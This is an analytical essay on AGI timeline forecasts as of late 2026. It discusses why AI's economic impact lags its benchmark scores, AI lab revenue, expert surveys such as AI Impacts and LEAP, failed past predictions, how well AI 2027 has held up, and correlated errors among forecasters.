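By November 2026 Patel believed it, and he explains why in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His main reason was that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions or found new fields. He also thinks AI's particular strengths, which are persistence and a knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects, are worth more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly want a proof for the understanding it brings, while an AI company only needs to know whether a new method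 gives it a better model.

He also thinks that large advances in AI can come from combining existing ideas. For example, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years before it appeared in 2017, because many researchers already knew about attention, its central technique.

Patel also cites some evidence that companies already rely on AI for research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer. The OpenAI figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it measures usage rather than results.

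Patel hasn't withdrawn his explanation of why AI is a poor employee, but he has changed his estimate of how long the problem will take to solve. His new estimate depends on continual learning being a problem that many quick experiments can solve. One reason for caution, from his own 2025 essay, is that it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, even though training models on checkable mathematics and code is a simple idea.

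### Slow adoption

The third explanation is that AI can already do more than people use it for. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the much slower process of getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around the new power source. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too.

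In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers the framework correct, but says a sudden break, for instance from AI improving itself, could change that. He says people should take this possibility seriously, but he doesn't believe that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan's best evidence is software, where adoption hasn't been slow. A year earlier, people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would increase enormously and programmers would become obsolete. He notes that many teams have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster and still need programmers, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing any piece of work that someone understands well enough to specify and people doing whatever lies between those pieces.

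This argument is stronger than the one about electric motors, but it is also different. If a team uses AI for all its code and still needs people, slow adoption isn't the reason. Either the people do something AI can't do yet, or someone has to take responsibility for the result.

Patel rejects slow adoption as an explanation, and in December 2025 he called it "cope". He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost at once. Firms regularly hire people they don't know without reorganizing to accommodate them, and Patel argues that a true AGI would be even easier to take on because it could read a company's whole message history in minutes.

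A machine that could really replace an employee wouldn't need forty years to spread, but some obstacles would remain. A hospital can hold a doctor responsible for a mistake, many professions require a licence, and voters may insist on human judges. These obstacles would delay AI's effects in medicine and law by years, but would hardly slow an AI company that wants to automate its own researchers.

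In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) defends a "responsible" scepticism that accepts how fast AI is improving but starts from the fact that extraordinary changes are rare. He thinks none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, so sceptics must allow that superintelligence could come soon. He also thinks the arguments show at most that change will be slower, patchier and smaller than enthusiasts expect, and don't show that enthusiasts are wrong about its direction.

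### Revenue

All three explanations have to account for how much customers pay for AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September, whereas Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

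Patel had predicted revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and took the low revenue of 2025 as proof that the models weren't much like human workers. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the total is $30 trillion, it was still 300 times what the two companies took in by July. If their revenue tripled every year from then, it would pass $1 trillion in the summer of 2028 and reach $30 trillion in 2031.

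That extrapolation isn't reliable for the later years, but it does show that a business can be tiny compared with the world's wage bill only five years before matching it. Revenue on this scale also counts against the simplest version of each explanation. Firms aren't too set in their ways to buy AI, and they find it worth paying for even though it can't learn on the job.

Customers are probably buying AI mainly for a few kinds of work, such as programming. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel, 2026) predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from fields where very capable AI is most valuable, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance. The best model scores only 12% on its benchmark of such work. Such concentration would help explain why revenue can rise sharply while McKinsey's figure for the share of companies where AI affects profit stays at 37%. Alternatively,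 many customers may be paying for experiments that will disappoint them, in which case some of the revenue won't last.

### Which explanations put AGI further off?

Slow adoption implies almost nothing about when AGI will arrive. It could delay AGI a little by leaving AI companies with less money to invest, but their revenue has beaten forecasts. If this explanation is right, unemployment could still be around 4% when somebody builds AGI, so low unemployment today doesn't show that AGI is far off.

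The difficulty of checking work implies a delay, though probably not a long one. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model so that AI's judgement about what is really valuable improves at a sixth of the speed of its skill at getting measurable results. This moves the forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. The inputs are guesses, but a delay of decades would require AI to almost stop improving at hard-to-check work, and the legal and conceptual tests show that it is still improving.

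Of the reasons ordinary work has changed less than test scores, only AI's inability to learn on the job could put AGI decades away. That could happen if lasting, efficient learning needs an idea nobody has had yet, which would be one of the ideas Benson-Tilsen argues are missing. If Greenblatt is right that AI only needs to get better at things it can already do a little, this inability is just another source of delay.

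How much forgetting matters also depends on the definition. An AI that forgot everything each evening might still count as a Superhuman AI Researcher if it could read its notes quickly enough the next morning. It would have a harder time meeting the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI, because many office tasks require knowledge of the particular workplace.

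## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

People who can't settle these arguments for themselves may reasonably ask what most experts think. Large groups of experts predict much later dates for AGI than the heads of AI companies do, which is the best outside evidence for long timelines. But the experts also forecast things that have since happened, and many of these happened sooner than they predicted.

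### What the surveys found

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys are very similar, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the third, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023. About 1,700 of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use the machines. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

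A year earlier, the even-odds date had been 2060. It had moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the year ChatGPT came out.

People still quote the 2047 figure as what experts think. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, contrasts it with prediction markets and with models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. The 2047 figure comes from answers that researchers gave eleven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and those answers were two and a half years old when the review came out.

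The other large forecast comes from the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that AGI comes this century. Assuming it does, their median date was 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The panel's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Both groups answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

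These dates look similar to older ones. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050.

| Survey | What the experts forecast | Even odds by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 | about 27 to 38 |
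| 2016 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | the same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | the same | 2047 | 24 |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP's definition, if AGI comes this century | 2050 | 24 |

Different people answered different questions, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Still, between the first row and the last, AI went from struggling to label photographs to doing a week's programming, yet experts still put AGI around the middle of the century. They may have been right all along, or they may say "a few decades" because they have no good way to estimate.

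### One survey, five dates

The 2023 forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of the researchers and asked them in how many years the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put even odds at 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's at 2057, 34 years away, although both groups had the same expertise and were thinking about the same event.

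The survey also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years, or 2042. Another group forecast when machines could take over every occupation, which gave 2116. That group first had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

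So somebody quoting this survey can choose between 2040, 2042, 2047, 2057 and 2116. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the answers about tasks and occupations, since the two questions are so alike, and showing the range of individual answers. Combining them would make the headline date later than 2047. But most researchers don't seem to have a settled estimate, and no way of combining the answers can fix that.

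### Doubts about current methods

A third survey is popular with sceptics because it asked about methods rather than dates. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published it in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

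This supports Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's claim that ideas are missing, but it doesn't show how long they will take to find. A researcher who expected one more invention in 2026 and AGI in 2028 could also have answered "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had only just become prominent, and someone could call its growth since then either scaling or a new method.

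The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the report identified, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. AI has since become far better at long tasks, at least in software, but it still can't learn continuously.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. They presumably know less about AI than the people who build it, so this is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

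### Optimists who were wrong

Sceptics can point out that AI researchers have been promising too much for sixty years. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

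In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for use in radiology, and hospitals were still short of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and a tool that reads one kind of scan well may be useless for another.

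Also in 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it didn't. Driverless taxis did arrive, and by spring 2025 Alphabet's Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in parts of a few American cities. Engineers had impressive demonstrations many years before they had a service the public could use, because a car has to cope with rare situations as well as ordinary ones.

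AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions. By September, it had marked one as a hit and four as missed. The hit was the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Hinton's forecast, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

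The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be the boldest, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. It also gives the same mark to a forecast that comes true a year late as to one that never does. Amodei's mistake was mostly about timing, since AI was writing nearly all the code at many software teams by 2026, but Simon's forecast still hasn't come true 41 years after its deadline.

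These failures are a good reason to distrust confidence based on a demonstration and a feeling that the rest will be easy. Simon had nothing like the measured trends that forecasters use now. But trends can also mislead, and researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 15 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys.

Pessimists have a better record than optimists, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who predicted every year from 1956 to 2021 that AGI would not arrive within five years would have been right all 66 times, and would have the same record today whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080.

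### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts about particular abilities are a fairer test because they can turn out too fast or too slow. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of these forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies mostly expected progress a little too soon. Someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

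Todd had made some of the forecasts himself, as a member of the LEAP panel. He expected more progress than most of the panel did on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days, and on LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests competitive programming.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
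| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest, because METR published the new figure while panellists were still answering. The same experts thought the horizon would probably reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, which still looked about right in October. If his forecast holds, one more doubling during 2027 would take the horizon past eight hours sooner than all three groups expected.

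Here the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, as they did for AGI itself. Todd's ranking is an average over a fairly small number of questions, and a different set might reverse the order of the groups in the middle.

Todd attributes part of his error to misjudging how test scores grow. Suppose the ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubles every few months. A score that starts at 2% then rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each time will predict a final score of 14% instead of 57%. Todd says he corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

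The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people it criticises. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow, but not yet too fast. Forecasts for the end of 2025 had all come due, and their record was more mixed. In one survey, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best score was 81%. But *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that a model had passed the median end-of-2025 forecast for FrontierMath a year early. The forecasts that were too slow also missed by much more, so Todd's main conclusion probably still holds.

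#### The forecast that was 28 years out

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, but AI solved one 21 months after the survey.

The researchers' median was 2054, but if we assume the same chance every year until then, they gave it about a 4% chance of happening as early as it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or help substantially by 2040, which works out at about 6% a year. Todd himself gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure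 fantasy".

Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise is not a good reason to dismiss a forecaster. But researchers, superforecasters and Todd were all surprised, and in the same direction as on most of the other questions.

### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* is the best test of the other side's forecasts, since many readers thought its scenario absurdly fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its figures for 2025 with what happened. They calculated a pace for each figure and estimated that, overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July 2026, their preliminary estimate was 75%.

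In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expected it somewhat later, because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow.

The score depends on choices the forecasters could have made differently. They averaged by category, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, or 84% using the median. On time horizons, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, because the published graph contained an error. The forecasters graded their own work and so have an interest in the result, though they chose the less flattering average.

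Some predictions were far off. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The speedup matters more to their forecast than any test score, and their estimate of it changed this much partly because nobody can measure it well.

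AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most of the forecasts Todd reviewed. *AI 2027* predicted progress at 1.3 to 1.5 times the actual speed, but it was still a better guide to 2026 than a panel whose forecast for December had nearly come true by May.

### Knowing the speed without knowing the distance

None of this has yet tested a serious forecast of AGI. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so those predictions run to about 2030, and the forecasts from LEAP's experts run to 2050. So far we only have results on tests. A sceptic can accept them all and still deny that they show how much is left to do, because someone can predict the rate of progress correctly without knowing how far away AGI is.

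AAAI (2025) similarly warns in its chapter on evaluation that benchmarks are proxies for abilities and don't necessarily generalise to new domains. Three-quarters of its survey respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI was holding back research.

The forecasts about the wider economy fit this view. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on tests and were roughly right about the economy, as we would expect if the tests leave out something important. But Todd made his forecast while thinking that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so its accuracy doesn't favour the sceptics by much.

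Whether the forecasting record should change someone's date for AGI depends on why they chose that date. Benson-Tilsen's date doesn't rest on slow benchmark progress, so fast progress gives little reason to change it. The record is a bigger problem for many of the surveyed researchers. In 2023 they predicted that machines would beat people at every task in 2047, and a year later they predicted that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem in 2054. These were different surveys, but it is odd to expect AI to beat people at every task before it can solve such a problem, which is one of those tasks. They evidently thought it would be roughly the last thing AI would manage.

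They could now conclude that AGI is much nearer than they thought, or that hard mathematics needs less general intelligence than they thought. Benson-Tilsen drew the second lesson from ChatGPT. That conclusion is reasonable, but anyone who draws it has to admit that they were wrong about which abilities signal AGI, and so should give more weight to AGI arriving either earlier or later than they forecast.

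The latest forecasts show the same gap. Tadepalli (2026) first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings about how far AI has automated AI research at Anthropic, then decided that people were changing their minds too quickly and wrote *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts at everything, because it may need data that nobody can collect inside an AI company. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

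### Shared mistakes

If a thousand people make forecasts independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out. AI forecasters read the same papers and talk to one another, so theirs often don't. Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasters a group is worth. If *n* is its size and *r* is the correlation between any two members' errors, the number is:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is only 0.2, the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey provide about as much information as five independent forecasters, and a group of 59 provides as much as 4.7. Surveying more than a few dozen people therefore adds almost no information.

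The figure of 59 comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers attendees of a single 2026 summit who agreed to share their answers. Attendees had also circulated memos and voted on them, and one commenter worried that these had influenced the results. Someone familiar with the survey agreed that they had, but thought many people had answered before reading the memos. That only slightly reduces the concern, because members of such a small community have influenced one another for years, as their shared reaction to METR's report recently showed.

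The AAAI report says academic researchers learned to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future after several "winters", when support dried up because researchers had promised too much. Most of them may therefore say "decades" because it is the safe answer. Forecasts also vary with researchers' backgrounds. In all three of the AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, though both groups publish at the same conferences.

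Deferring to the larger group is therefore no safer than deferring to the better-informed one. On FrontierMath and the Millennium problem, the average of everybody's forecasts would still have been far too slow.
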